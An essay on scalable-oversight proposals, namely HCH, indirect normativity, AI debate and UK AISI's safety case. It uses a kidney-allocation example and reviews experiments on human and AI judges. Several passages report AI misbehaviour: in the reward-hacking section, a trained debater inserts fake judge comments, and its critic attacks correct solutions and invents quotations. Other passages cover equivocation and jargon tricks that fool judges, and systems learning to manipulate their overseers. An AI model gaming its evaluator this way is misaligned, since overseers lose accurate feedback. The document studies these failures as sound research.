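In Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano thinks that some function probably describes his preferences, but he doesn't know what it is and doubts that it has a simple form. So he defines the value of a possible world as how good he would judge it to be after an idealized process of reflection. This lets him refer to the function without knowing it, just as someone can refer to the millionth prime number without knowing its digits. An AI system wouldn't know the function at first either, but Christiano expects it to act sensibly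 given its uncertainty about what he would conclude.

He also suggests applying the definition to actions instead of worlds. Worlds are enormous, and people might have to become very different before they could evaluate one, whereas actions are "close to home". The reflection then only has to be as wise as the AI system it guides. The system couldn't choose an action because of a consequence it can't foresee, even if that consequence would please people.

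The phrase "idealized process of reflection" still leaves unspecified all the choices about time, company and temperament that changed the kidney judge's verdict. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to replace such a phrase with something exact. He defined the values to pursue as whatever a detailed simulation of a person would eventually settle on if placed in a hypothetical environment with powerful resources. As far as he knew, this was the first precise goal to meet a "not terrible" bar, meaning that an AI system could pursue it without restrictions and not obviously cause a disaster, but he didn't consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

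That requirement is much easier to meet than getting every answer right. The simulated person might never decide between the two kidney patients and still be certain that an AI system shouldn't kill both of them.

A process like this can also correct some of its own faults. If the researcher forgot to give the simulated person any company, the person might notice that loneliness was distorting their judgement and ask for some. The researcher would then only need to set up the process well enough for the person inside to improve it.

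But after a century of thinking, the person might accept an argument that they would have recognized as a trick on the first day, and then see nothing to repair. A researcher can describe this failure before running the process. Calling it a failure requires some standard other than the process itself, which is awkward for anyone who wants the process to define the right answer.

### Hugh and his copies

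Christiano (2018) presents his next proposal in *Humans Consulting HCH*, a post from 2016 that he later republished. He imagines a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers every question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. In effect, Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. This proposal doesn't need anyone to think for a century. HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH".

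Suppose Hugh has an hour to decide who gets the kidney. He asks one copy of himself how long the kidney would last in each patient, another what the hospital has told people on the waiting list, and a third whether his first impression was unfair to either patient. Each copy also has an hour and can pass parts of its question to further copies, so together they may do thousands of years of thinking.

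Christiano said in the post that HCH had plenty of problems but was the best way he knew to specify "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely. The definition fits in one line. If H(*Q*, *f*) is the answer Hugh gives to question *Q* when he can consult a machine *f*, then HCH is a machine for which

*f*(*Q*) = H(*Q*, *f*) for every question *Q*.

This equation may have more than one solution. If Hugh always passes his question on unchanged and repeats whatever comes back, a machine that always says yes and one that always says no both satisfy the equation. A commenter on the post, cousin_it, suggested a worse possibility, an answer that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. Christiano agreed that HCH isn't uniquely defined, even for a particular person, if a question can lead back to itself. He added that researchers would have to work to rule out a bad solution and shouldn't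 expect a method to find the good one automatically.

One way to rule out circles is to limit the number of levels. The copies at the bottom answer without a machine, and those at each higher level can consult only the level below. The same commenter asked what HCH could do with ten levels if each person had one day and could ask ten questions. That is 1,111,111,111 days of thinking, or about three million years. Christiano guessed that this might be enough to get from knowing no calculus to discovering general relativity if the copies could also refer to stored material, though he said most people were less optimistic. The commenter pointed out that nobody can become fluent in calculus in one day.

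With a limit on levels, HCH gives one definite answer for a given Hugh, apart from any randomness in Hugh himself. But somebody chose the number of levels, the number of questions and the length of the day. Another commenter, Rafael Harth, described HCH as a family of schemes that differ in who the human is and how long they have to think. A version with Hugh's sister in his place would be equally precise, but if she cares more than he does about promises, her version may give the kidney to the older patient and his to the younger one.

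### How HCH is related to debate

In *How should AI debate be judged?* (2020), a discussion started by the researcher Abram Demski, Christiano wrote that HCH and debate "seem equivalent" in the limit and gave a reason for each direction of the equivalence.

HCH can work out how a perfectly played debate would end. If the judge has ten minutes, each copy of Hugh gets ten minutes too. The top copy asks, for each possible opening, whether Alice would win with it. The copies below ask the same about each of Bob's replies, and the copies at the bottom read a finished debate and give a verdict, as the judge would.

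A debate can also establish what HCH would answer. Suppose Alice claims that HCH would choose the younger patient, and says what the top Hugh's copies told him. If she is lying, either Hugh wouldn't have drawn that conclusion from those reports or one of the reports is false, and Bob says which. If a report is false, the debate moves down to the copy it concerns, and continues this way until it reaches a single Hugh with a few reports in front of him. The judge, who has as many minutes as Hugh, only has to decide what Hugh would do next.

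Christiano's two-line comment isn't a proof, and it doesn't imply that HCH and debate would give the same answer to the same question. To reproduce HCH with debate, Alice and Bob debate what HCH would say about the kidney, and a debate about who should get the kidney might end differently. But if each procedure can reproduce the other, then HCH gives debate a target that researchers can write down, and doubts about whether HCH should be the target also apply to debate.

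### An expensive computation called M

The safety case by Buhl and colleagues uses a target of the same kind. They wrote it at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body where Irving was working. It sets out the argument a developer would have to make to show that a system trained by debate is safe. Part of that argument is that the system mostly gives correct answers. Nobody can check this directly, because people need debate for questions whose answers they can't check.

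In its online edition of the safety case, UK AISI therefore takes a detour. It describes a computation, M, that produces every possible argument and counterargument at every stage and asks simulated human judges about every path through the resulting tree. M is far too expensive to run. The developer then has to defend two separate claims:

1. Debate produces the same outputs as M, or as a slightly altered version of M.
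2. For most questions, those outputs are true.

The first claim is mathematical, and UK AISI wants a proof of it. The main danger is an obfuscated argument, which has a hidden error that M would find by looking everywhere but a debate might miss. UK AISI hoped that a new form of debate, called prover-estimator debate, would solve this. One debater breaks a claim into smaller ones, and the other states how probable each one is.

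The second claim would be just as doubtful if someone had a computer large enough to run M in full, because it does not involve debate.

### What would make M right?

UK AISI lists three conditions for M's outputs to be true and adds that people would have to search hard for problems the list leaves out.

The first condition is that a tree of arguments is a good way to find the truth. Some truths may not fit into one. A nurse who has cared for hundreds of transplant patients may be able to tell that a patient won't keep taking the medication, but not be able to give an argument a stranger could check step by step.

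A worse problem arises if the tree makes a false claim look proven. UK AISI worries that a debater could use one word in two senses in different parts of the tree. Alice might argue in one branch that the younger patient has the greater need, because a kidney would give that patient more extra years. In another branch, she might argue that a hospital should help whoever has the greater need, because that person could die first. A judge who sees only one branch may accept its argument, whichever branch it is. Together the branches imply that the younger patient should get the kidney, although the older one is in more danger of dying. Some forms of debate let a debater expose the change in meaning by questioning the opponent about both branches, but prover-estimator debate doesn't.

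The second condition is that the simulated judges are accurate. Real people's verdicts must be close enough to the truth, and the simulated verdicts close enough to theirs. Developers could test people on mathematics, where the answers are known, but someone who judges mathematics well may judge other subjects badly. Where answers aren't known, UK AISI proposes checking whether verdicts look roughly reasonable and avoid known biases. It concedes that there may be unknown biases, that it is hard to say how much error would be too much, and that getting good human input will be one of the most difficult parts of the case. A model meant to predict people's verdicts might also deliberately misrepresent them.

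The third condition is stability, which means that small changes in the probabilities that go into M don't change its answer. This matters because training would only bring debate close to M. Suppose a conclusion holds only if ten independent claims are all true. If each claim has a 95% chance of being true, the conclusion has about a 60% chance. If each has a 92% chance, that falls to about 43%, and the answer changes from yes to no. UK AISI wasn't sure how to show that M is stable and left the space for evidence blank. In prover-estimator debate, a question that fails this condition gets no answer, which is safe but doesn't much help a hospital decide who should get its only kidney.

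UK AISI states the second claim more briefly in a companion post on systematic human error. It treats the human judge as an oracle H, which takes a question and returns an answer that may differ each time. M(H) denotes the computation M when M consults H, and the developer assumes that "M(H) is safe".

M can reduce the effect of random errors by repeating a question and taking the majority answer. If a judge answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, the majority of 101 answers will be correct about 98% of the time. But if a shared prejudice makes the judge wrong 60% of the time, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time. To avoid this systematic error, M has to ask a different question that doesn't trigger the prejudice. UK AISI calls this "a lot to ask of M". It suggests assuming instead that H is wrong on at most a small fraction of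 questions, though we don't know which ones.

For the résumés, the different question is fairly clear, because it can be about the same résumé without a name. For the kidney, M's question to the judge could be about medical charts or letters, and whoever designs M has to know which of these triggers the prejudice.

### One changed verdict

A very small version of M shows how the judge's verdicts determine the answer. Alice argues for the younger patient and Bob for the older one. Alice opens, Bob replies and Alice closes. There are two possible statements at each turn, so there are eight possible debates. The judge's verdict on each is 1 if Alice wins and 0 if Bob does.

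| Alice's opening | Bob's reply | Verdicts on Alice's two closing statements | Best result for Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | First | 1, 0 | 1 |
| First | Second | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Second | First | 0, 1 | 1 |
| Second | Second | 1, 0 | 1 |

M works backwards from the verdicts. Alice speaks last, so she gets the larger number in each pair, as in the final column. Bob chooses the reply before that, so he gives her the smaller of the two results that follow each opening. Her first opening is therefore worth 0, because Bob will give his second reply. Her second opening is worth 1 whatever Bob says. She chooses it and wins, and M's answer is the younger patient. In one line:

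max( min(1, 0), min(1, 1) ) = 1

If Alice and Bob play well, the judge in a debate hears one of the eight exchanges and reaches the same answer.

In the last row, Alice might open by saying that the hospital should do as much good as it can from now on. Bob replies that the older patient has already endured six years of dialysis. Alice can close by saying that no kidney will give those years back, and the judge accepts this, which is the first 1 in the last pair. A second judge agrees with the first about the other seven debates but thinks that past hardship gives a person a claim, so this judge rejects Alice's closing statement and the last pair becomes (0, 0).

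Bob will now answer Alice's second opening with his second reply, so both of her openings are worth 0. Alice loses, and the kidney goes to the older patient.

Debate has matched M perfectly with both judges, so the first of UK AISI's two claims holds in both cases. Neither judge has misunderstood dialysis or made a logical error. Debate carries the judge's values from the closing statements up to the final answer without correcting them. A longer debate could include warnings about bias, but the same judge would decide whether to believe them.

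Reversing any one of the first judge's eight verdicts would have changed the result in only two cases, because Alice wins by having a good answer to each of Bob's two replies. In the tree with a million debates from the first section, Alice and Bob each speak three times and choose among ten statements. For Alice to be sure of winning, a thousand of the verdicts must favor her, one for each way Bob could play. If she has only one winning strategy, reversing any one of those thousand defeats her, so a judge can be right about 99.9999% of the debates and still give the wrong answer.

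### Who builds the tree?

The tree also depends on what the debaters are allowed to say. A higher word limit might give Alice a third possible closing statement, and if the second judge accepted it, she would win again.

In the companion post, UK AISI says that several design decisions belong to M rather than to the debate that imitates it. These include whether to use counterarguments, when to consult the human judge and how to train the judges. According to the safety case, H could also be an average or a sample of several people's judgements. Averaging the judgements of the two judges in the small tree would give 0.5 for the one closing statement on which they differ, and someone would have to specify what M does with that value.

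Wording also matters. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe how their team at OpenAI tested debate with people in late 2019. The questions came from a book of physics puzzles, such as whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. When the debaters had to make precise claims in 250 characters, the dishonest debater could exploit any ambiguity by claiming to have meant whatever was most convenient at that point.

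The dishonest debater could also win by choosing how to divide up the problem. Barnes and colleagues found that dishonest arguments often broke a question down in the wrong way, then made claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer. The honest debater did worse when limited to attacking this breakdown than when making their own argument. The team changed the rules so that both debaters made their own arguments at the same time, and each could question copies of the other about what earlier statements meant.

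These changes probably help with the kidney question too, for example by exposing Alice's two senses of "need". But the researchers could tell that a breakdown was misleading because they knew what the water would do. Alice will want to break the kidney question down into how much each patient would gain, and Bob into what the hospital owes each patient. Each will call the other's breakdown misleading, and no experiment can settle the disagreement. Barnes and colleagues wanted questions with one clearly right answer, which would have ruled out the kidney question, and they had trouble with several that turned out to allow a reasonable case for the other side.

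### Good people in a bad bureaucracy

Yudkowsky doubts that a large system made of good people would itself be good. His *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018) criticizes amplification rather than debate. In amplification, many copies of a weaker system work together, as the copies of Hugh do, and researchers then train a new system to imitate the whole group. Christiano's answers appear alongside the criticisms.

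Yudkowsky borrows an example from the philosopher John Searle. A man who speaks only English sits in a room and follows written rules for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside receive sensible answers in Chinese, which the man doesn't understand. Searle used this to argue that the whole system doesn't understand Chinese. Yudkowsky thinks the system could understand Chinese even if the man doesn't, and draws a different lesson. If the conversation is about what to order in a restaurant, the man's own taste in food has no effect on the order, because he doesn't know that he is ordering. Similarly, in what Yudkowsky calls a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", thousands of kind people who each handle a small step may together do something terrible that none of them can see.

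Christiano agrees that good parts don't guarantee a good whole. But he says that when a system goes wrong, it is because something in it is optimizing for the wrong thing. His plan is to start with weak agents that don't optimize for the wrong thing, combine them in a way that adds ability without introducing such optimization, and repeat. This depends on whether people can break hard thinking into parts that each make sense on their own, which Christiano hoped to settle by experiment.

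In the kidney tree, the judge who decides whether lost years count knows what the argument is about, so the judge's values affect the answer. They might not in a much larger tree, because a judge could approve a formula for ranking patients without knowing that it would put everyone over sixty last.

Yudkowsky also objects that amplification has no outside check. A Go program can improve by training on the results of its own longer calculations because the rules of Go determine who won. He imagines a different program whose moves improve somewhat the longer it thinks. Researchers train a second program to imitate what the first would conclude after a hundred steps, then a third to imitate the second after more steps, and so on. Without rules to determine who won, these programs can only reach the opinion the first would eventually have settled on. Christiano accepts that amplification can't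 do better than letting the person think for as long as they like. He doesn't find this a strong objection because he expects people, even those with little time, to converge on good enough answers eventually.

This reply is more convincing if "good enough" means avoiding disaster than if it means deciding between the kidney patients. The two judges in the small tree could think for years and still disagree about whether past hardship gives someone a claim.

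Yudkowsky also expects that a very capable system trained to win the approval of ordinary people with one day to think would learn to manipulate them. Debate deliberately trains systems to win approval, but relies on the opponent to expose manipulation. HCH doesn't have this protection, which works only if the judge believes the opponent.

Yudkowsky is more hopeful about exact imitation. A perfect copy of a person would have that person's values, whether or not anyone could describe them. He writes that he would be fairly comfortable giving control over the future to a few people he names, including Christiano, since he expects they would hand it back. He doubts that anyone could make a good enough copy without first building a dangerously powerful AI, and Christiano agrees that perfect imitation isn't plausible. But the idea shows the main appeal of using a procedure, which is that people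 can decide whom to trust without a theory of what is good, and do so all the time.

### Right by definition, or right in fact?

A procedure does replace part of the definition. Researchers who adopt HCH or M have a target exact enough to prove theorems about, and they don't have to write down how much a year of life is worth. They can also locate the source of a failure. If debate gives a different answer from M, the problem is in the debate game, and if M gives a bad answer, the problem is in the judges or the tree. Nobody could make that distinction if the target were defined only by a phrase like "unlimited time to think".

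But it isn't obvious what would make M's answer to a question about values bad. If the question is whether a piece of software will run faster, M can be wrong because the software may turn out to be slower. UK AISI hypothesizes that M answers a certain range of questions correctly, rather than defining truth as whatever M outputs, and in this safety case that range excludes value judgements.

As with any ideal judge, a researcher can treat M's answer about the kidney as right by definition or treat M as only a way of finding the right answer. In the first case, the opposite answer from the M built around the second judge is also right by definition. In the second, the researcher needs some knowledge of right answers that didn't come from M to estimate how often M errs.

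Similarly, cutting and choosing seems fair to the children with the cake as long as neither has a better claim to it. If one of them baked it, or the other hasn't eaten all day, they may disagree about whether to use the procedure, and the procedure can't settle that.

Christiano thought that systems approximating HCH might follow a person's enlightened judgement, at least when the person is "suitably prudent and wise". Choosing such a person is much easier than defining prudence and wisdom, and hospitals already do so when they appoint ethics committees. But the two judges who disagreed about six years of dialysis could both be on such a committee, so choosing people this way wouldn't settle their disagreement.

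## Can ordinary judges make an ideal one unnecessary?

The second reply to the charge is that debate can rely on ordinary judges. If debaters point out a judge's oversights and possible biases, an ordinary person might reach the right verdicts, and nobody would have to describe an idealized judge.

A proponent who gives this reply can accept that an idealized judge sets the standard in theory, yet hold that real judges can work without a definition of it, just as shopkeepers weigh flour accurately without knowing how physicists define the kilogram. But somebody has to test the shop's scales with a trusted weight, and a real judge needs some test too.

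### Above and below the threshold

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell describe debate as an amplifier that could make a judge's verdicts better or worse. Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, argue over whether a company should hire Eve, and the judge is prejudiced against her name but will correct for this when somebody points it out. Bob hints that Eve wouldn't fit in. Alice replies that a name is no evidence of how well someone works, and she wins the debate. Training then teaches both debaters not to appeal to the prejudice. A second judge has the same prejudice but enjoys hearing it confirmed. Bob wins with his hint, so both debaters learn to hint more skilfully, and the verdicts may end up more prejudiced than if the judge had read Eve's résumé without a debate.

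Irving and Askell therefore suspect that debate works only with judges above some threshold of ability. The change at that threshold could be abrupt because training rewards only winning. Consider a simplified game in which each debater chooses between an honest argument and a trick. If the judge favors the trick over the honest argument in 49% of debates, well-trained debaters will give it up, but if the judge favors it in 51%, they will use it every time.

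Irving and Askell call the threshold "only intuition" and don't know whether people are above it. Debate may neither clearly help nor clearly harm a wide middle range of judges. The threshold may also vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall below it on many of them.

The hypothesis is about faults, but debate would amplify anything a judge responds to. That includes concerns that may not be faults, such as the wish to honor commitments to people on a waiting list.

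### Superjudges

If people chosen at random judge debates too poorly, researchers could look for better judges. Irving and Askell draw on the Good Judgment Project, in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that some amateurs were much better at forecasting world events than their peers and many professionals. These "superforecasters" stayed accurate for years, seemed less prone to cognitive biases, and did better still in teams. Among forecasters in general, brief training in probability still helped a year or two later. Irving and Askell hope that researchers could find, train or assemble "superjudges" for debate in a similar way.

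To find good judges, researchers could compare candidates' verdicts with those of other judges, people who had more time to think, or recognized experts. Knowing a subject may not make someone good at judging debates about it, since expert political forecasters sometimes do worse than non-experts. To train judges, researchers could try practice, peer review, tournaments, or argument mapping (diagramming how claims support one another). They could also use panels of judges, or restrict debaters to a style that people judge well. Irving and Askell guess that calm, factual debates would be easier to judge than emotional ones, but they acknowledge that the opposite could be true.

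There may be too few superjudges. Irving and Askell can't rule out needing thousands or tens of thousands of people for millions of short tasks. If a model predicts the superjudges' verdicts instead, Irving's worry that the judge must be aligned first applies again.

Unlike moral judgements, forecasts can also be checked against outcomes. Someone who gives a candidate an 80% chance of winning an election finds out who won. A hospital can find out how long a kidney lasted, but not who should have received it. The remaining ways of selecting superjudges all compare people with other people, and each involves some idealization. The kidney judge's verdict changed between a month's thought and a year's, so a researcher who selects judges by their agreement with people who thought for a month will choose different superjudges from one who uses people who thought for a year.

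Researchers could instead select judges on factual questions and hope that their skill carries over. Irving and Askell ask whether judging ability transfers between subjects, which they consider essential for trusting debate where nobody knows the answer. Suppose two candidates each pick the right side in 95 of 100 debates about physics. Then, in a debate about which patient should get a kidney, one chooses the younger patient and the other chooses the older. Their physics scores are a good reason to think both understood the arguments, but they don't show which verdict is better.

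### What should the judge be asked to do?

Even a superjudge needs to know what it means to pick a winner. Demski raised this problem in 2020 when he asked how judges should decide debates. The obvious instruction, to choose the answer that seems more likely to be true, can give debaters very little to learn from. In the debate about counting primes, suppose Alice and Bob give different totals, and Alice has correctly stated how many primes are in the lower half, which is the first step of a winning strategy. The judge can't check that count and has no idea who is right, so an honest verdict is close to random, and Alice gets no credit for the step she most needs to learn. If Bob later catches her in a mistake, that isn't evidence for his total.

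High school debating has a different rule, on which any statement that nobody refutes counts as established. Demski rejected it. Christiano proposed a rule that depends on how much time is left:

- When no time is left, the judge makes a best guess from what the debaters have said.
- When *N* + 1 steps are left and nobody challenges a statement, the judge assumes that its speaker could have defended it in a debate of *N* steps.

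Under OpenAI's rules at the end of 2019, a challenge turned the rest of the debate into a shorter one about the disputed statement, and the result of that debate decided the winner. If Bob has plenty of time to attack Alice's count for the lower half but lets it stand, the judge can treat his silence as evidence that the count is correct.

The assumption behind the rule is false early in training, when Bob may stay silent because he hasn't noticed the mistake. Even after training, Christiano wrote, the judge knows only that neither debater expects to gain much from a challenge. He called it an open research question how much anyone can conclude when both answers survive this way. In practice, his team told judges to assume both answers were reasonable. The winner was usually the debater whose arguments were simple enough to support fully in the time available.

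The researcher Vanessa Kosoy answered Demski's question differently. She thought judges should report their honest opinion, and that researchers should solve the problem of weak early feedback another way, such as by first training the system on debates between people. She also suggested replacing a win or loss with probabilities. If the judge gives Alice's answer a 70% chance of being correct and Bob's a 40% chance, Alice's reward is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 and Bob's is −0.3.

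Demski objected that honest judges would use what they know about the game. If the first debater takes the best answer and the second has to pick a different one, judges will learn that the second debater is usually wrong and may stop paying attention to the arguments. Kosoy's version avoids this by assigning one debater to argue yes and the other no. Demski also wanted debate to work even when the full justification is too large for any person to take in. Kosoy doubted this was possible, and would have been satisfied with answers that a person can fully understand but that an AI system finds much faster.

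The two rules can lead the same person to different verdicts. Suppose Bob says that the hospital has always told patients that kidneys go to whoever has waited longest. Alice has time to challenge him but doesn't, and the judge privately doubts the claim. Under Christiano's rule, the judge should assume that Bob could have defended it, which helps the older patient. Under Kosoy's rule, the judge goes by the doubt and may choose the younger patient. Even with an ordinary judge, then, somebody has to supply a rule before the verdict is determined.

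Choosing a rule requires much less than defining an idealized judge, because both of these rules are about how to find out what is true and neither requires a position on kidneys. But under both, a dispute about values ends with the judge's own view. If Alice denies that a waiting list is any kind of promise, she and Bob can narrow the disagreement until time runs out, and then the judge makes a best guess. Bob "could have defended" his claim about promises only in the sense that this judge would have kept accepting it.

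### How well do people judge?

The largest recent test gives the second reply some support. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports experiments in which 507 people answered questions about ten scientific and technological subjects that few of them knew well. The researchers arranged for about half to start with a false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Participants then chose between two statements, such as whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flight or only funded exploratory research. In the basic debate condition, they read a debate in which two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two statements, in three turns of up to 100 words each, and chose again.

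Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When people instead questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be chance. Combining several people's verdicts after a debate, with more weight given to confident people, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the debate with each other added nothing. Judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but only slightly more than a quarter of verdicts were that confident.

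So debaters can correct people who start out wrong, even without knowing what those people believe. But judges were still wrong more than 40% of the time after a debate, and nobody had trained these debaters to win. Irving and Askell warned that in an experiment with unpractised debaters, honesty might win only because nobody had yet learned to lie well.

People can be harder to persuade when they already care about a subject. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited judges with strong and differing beliefs about COVID-19 and tested them on 121 difficult claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. Debate helped these judges too, but less than it helped the people in the 2026 experiments, who had started with lower accuracy.

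In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a debater could win with tricks. They had AI models debate four detective stories with known culprits, with one side accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. They then rewrote one side's speeches in one of four ways: to dwell on whatever the judge had heard first, to be longer, to use impressive jargon, or to include logical fallacies. Each of 369 people judged one debate, with a bonus for naming the culprit.

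The tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). There were too few judges to establish an effect for any single trick. The researchers kept only rewritten debates that changed the verdict of at least one of six AI models, so these tricks were more effective than average, but training would also favour tricks that work.

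An 8.6-point advantage would easily be large enough for debaters to learn in the simplified game above, unless the opponent could cancel it. The experiment doesn't settle whether an opponent could, because the researchers left the other side's speeches unchanged. No debater warned the judge, for example, that the opponent was hiding a weak case behind jargon. Some evidence suggests that such a warning would help. People who correctly identified the side using a trick chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. However, only 30% identified it without help, and they may already have been more careful readers.

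Judges in the same study were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. The order never changed within a story, so part of the gap may be because the two stories in which that side spoke first were easier.

Giving judges more time and information doesn't reliably help either. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested 106 people on 48 questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Each person saw an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about twenty minutes researching it online. Half also received the model's suggestions about what to look up. They got 73% right, compared with 74% for the others. Both groups became more confident in the model's answer after researching it, even when it was wrong. Several people explained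 that they had found nothing to contradict it.

No opponent argued against the model in that experiment, and an opponent would be there to supply the contradiction that people failed to find. In a smaller preliminary experiment, Recchia and colleagues showed some people one short argument for each answer. These people got 73% right, those without the arguments got 69%, and the model alone got 75%. The researchers say their results imply little about longer debates, but the results do cast doubt on the idea that an ordinary person becomes more like an idealized judge just by having more time to look things up.

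### When debaters train against the judge

Debate is a training method, but none of these experiments trained debaters against their judges, and a judge who copes well with untrained debaters may not cope with trained ones. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained debaters this way, with a weaker AI model as the judge. A debater called Alice solved a competition-style mathematics problem, a second debater called Bob criticized her solution, and the judge decided whether her final answer was right. The researchers knew the correct answers but didn't use them in the training. For comparison, they trained another Alice without Bob.

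When Alice was alone with the judge, she learned to exploit its mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. By 30% of the way through training, she was inserting comments that seemed to come from the judge in about 90% of her solutions. Her rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell. When Bob was there, the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones stayed roughly steady for much longer.

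| Training method | Alice's best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Debate with Bob | 74.7% |
| Correct answers instead of a judge | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge and the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues think the more important result is that accuracy stayed near its peak, because without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training. This is good evidence that an opponent can protect a weak judge from a stronger system.

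Bob, however, learned to exploit the judge too. In early experiments he wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate, until the researchers limited their length, trying limits of up to 150 words. Some versions of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but he soon learned in training to attack them anyway. When the researchers deliberately weakened the judge, he made up quotations and accused Alice of misreading the problem.

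In a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare Bob to a defence attorney who argues the case regardless of guilt. They keep only Alice's first answer after training, so Bob's lies do no harm if her answers improve. They also suggest that strong enough training will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something else in the training prevents it. If they are right, no judge is good enough alone, and the threshold depends on the rules of the game as well as the judge.

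Their plan also changes who the ordinary judge is, because they expect AI models to judge most of the debates while people design the rules and audit the results. A person auditing a debate about mathematics can look up the answer, but to audit one about the kidney, they would need some other way to recognize a bad result.

The research organization Arcadia Alignment (2026) imitated this kind of training with less computation. For each of 28 questions in programming, visual puzzles and formal mathematics, it generated 50 solutions and 50 criticisms of each solution, then selected those that did best with a weaker AI judge. On the programming questions, selecting the solutions the judge rated highest lowered accuracy. Adding a critic fixed this, but replacing an ordinary critic with one selected for winning made almost no difference. This is puzzling because the theory of debate relies on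 opponents becoming better at finding flaws. The organization warns that its method could have missed small benefits, and that competition may matter more on harder questions.

Debate can also make AI judges less accurate, as the pessimistic half of the threshold hypothesis predicts. In the 2026 experiments with 507 people, the researchers also instructed AI models to hold true or false beliefs before judging debates. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when it had the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it had the false one, so the debates moved its verdicts further towards its starting belief. With the false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2%. This difference suggests that judges of roughly similar ability can respond to debate in opposite ways, though acting on an instruction to believe something may not be much like having a prejudice.

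Earlier experiments gave mixed results. Most, as Buhl and colleagues point out, used the same reading test, in which the debaters could read a whole story but the judge saw only the passages they quoted. Short debates in 2022 didn't help people much, but experiments in 2023 and 2024 found that debate helped more than a single adviser. When judges could see everything the debaters saw, most of the benefit disappeared, and according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, debate did no better than asking the weaker model. Training debaters against an AI judge in 2024 improved the judge's accuracy by about 4%. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* may explain the pattern. It found, in Kenton and colleagues' summary, that debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

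### Scoring verdicts without an answer key

All these accuracy figures compare a verdict with an answer that somebody already had. The detective story names the culprit, and the mathematics problem has a solution. Even the controversial claims about COVID-19 were claims of fact. Irving and Askell put known answers first on their list of requirements for an experiment, because nobody could measure success without them. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda on the mistakes people make when they supervise AI, similarly assumes that an AI system's outputs have a true quality that someone could know in theory, even if nobody can see it yet.

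The results still matter for questions about values. A judge who is easily impressed by jargon will misjudge the medical evidence about a kidney, whatever they think about waiting lists. Debate may correct that mistake, so that the judge at least applies their values to the right facts.

Suppose, though, that researchers repeat the experiment on the kidney case with 507 people. Before the debate, 41% choose the older patient, and afterwards 58% do. In the question about supersonic flight, the researchers could tell that a similar change was an improvement because they knew which statement was true. In the kidney case, they don't know which choice is right, so they can't tell whether the change is an improvement. The debate may have helped people appreciate what the hospital owes to those who wait, or Bob may just have been more moving.

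Kenton and colleagues expect debate to be harder where correctness is unclear, because a judge may struggle to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest testing debate on such tasks by using a more powerful AI judge's verdicts in place of known correct answers. This would help check whether the weaker judge had misunderstood something. But if the two judges disagreed about the kidney, the researchers would have to assume that the more powerful one had better values, and would be treating it as their idealized judge.

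Voting has the same limitation. In the science experiment, giving more weight to confident people made groups more accurate. In the kidney case, the same weighting would favour people who feel sure about promises or about years of life, and nobody knows whether they are more likely to be right. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list biased judgement and contested values as separate obstacles to supervising AI in *AI alignment is a human problem*. Better judges would help with the bias, but unbiased people can still have different values.

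### Two résumés and two names

Irving's partial test tries to assess judges without known correct answers by requiring them to give the same verdict on résumés that differ only in the name. Irving and Askell based it on an earlier experiment with real employers, and would add a few steps of debate before the decision.

Each judge must see only one version, since anyone who saw both would guess the test's purpose. Researchers would show the two names to different groups of judges and compare how often each group said yes. The employers in the original experiment didn't know that anyone was studying them, but debate judges would, and they might try harder than usual to be fair. The debaters also need training before the test, so that they have a chance to learn subtle ways of using the name.

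Passing would be real progress, because it would be evidence that debate can remove a prejudice that affects real employers without anyone having to say who deserves the job. A simplified calculation shows how much it would leave undecided. Suppose a résumé has one of two names and states whether the applicant has a degree, relevant experience, and a two-year gap in employment. There are then 16 possible résumés and 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible rules for deciding which applicants to interview. Only 2⁸ = 256 of those rules ignore the name.

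The test therefore excludes more than 99% of the rules, but it can't narrow down the other 256. They differ on whether Eve's two years of caring for a parent count for or against her. Everybody gets an interview under one rule, nobody does under another, and only people with neither a degree nor experience do under a third.

A judge can also pass the test while remaining prejudiced. Real résumés contain addresses, schools and clubs, and a debater could use any of these to suggest what the name would have suggested. Researchers could vary those details too, but a school may also be evidence of what the applicant learned, so they would have to decide how much of its influence was legitimate.

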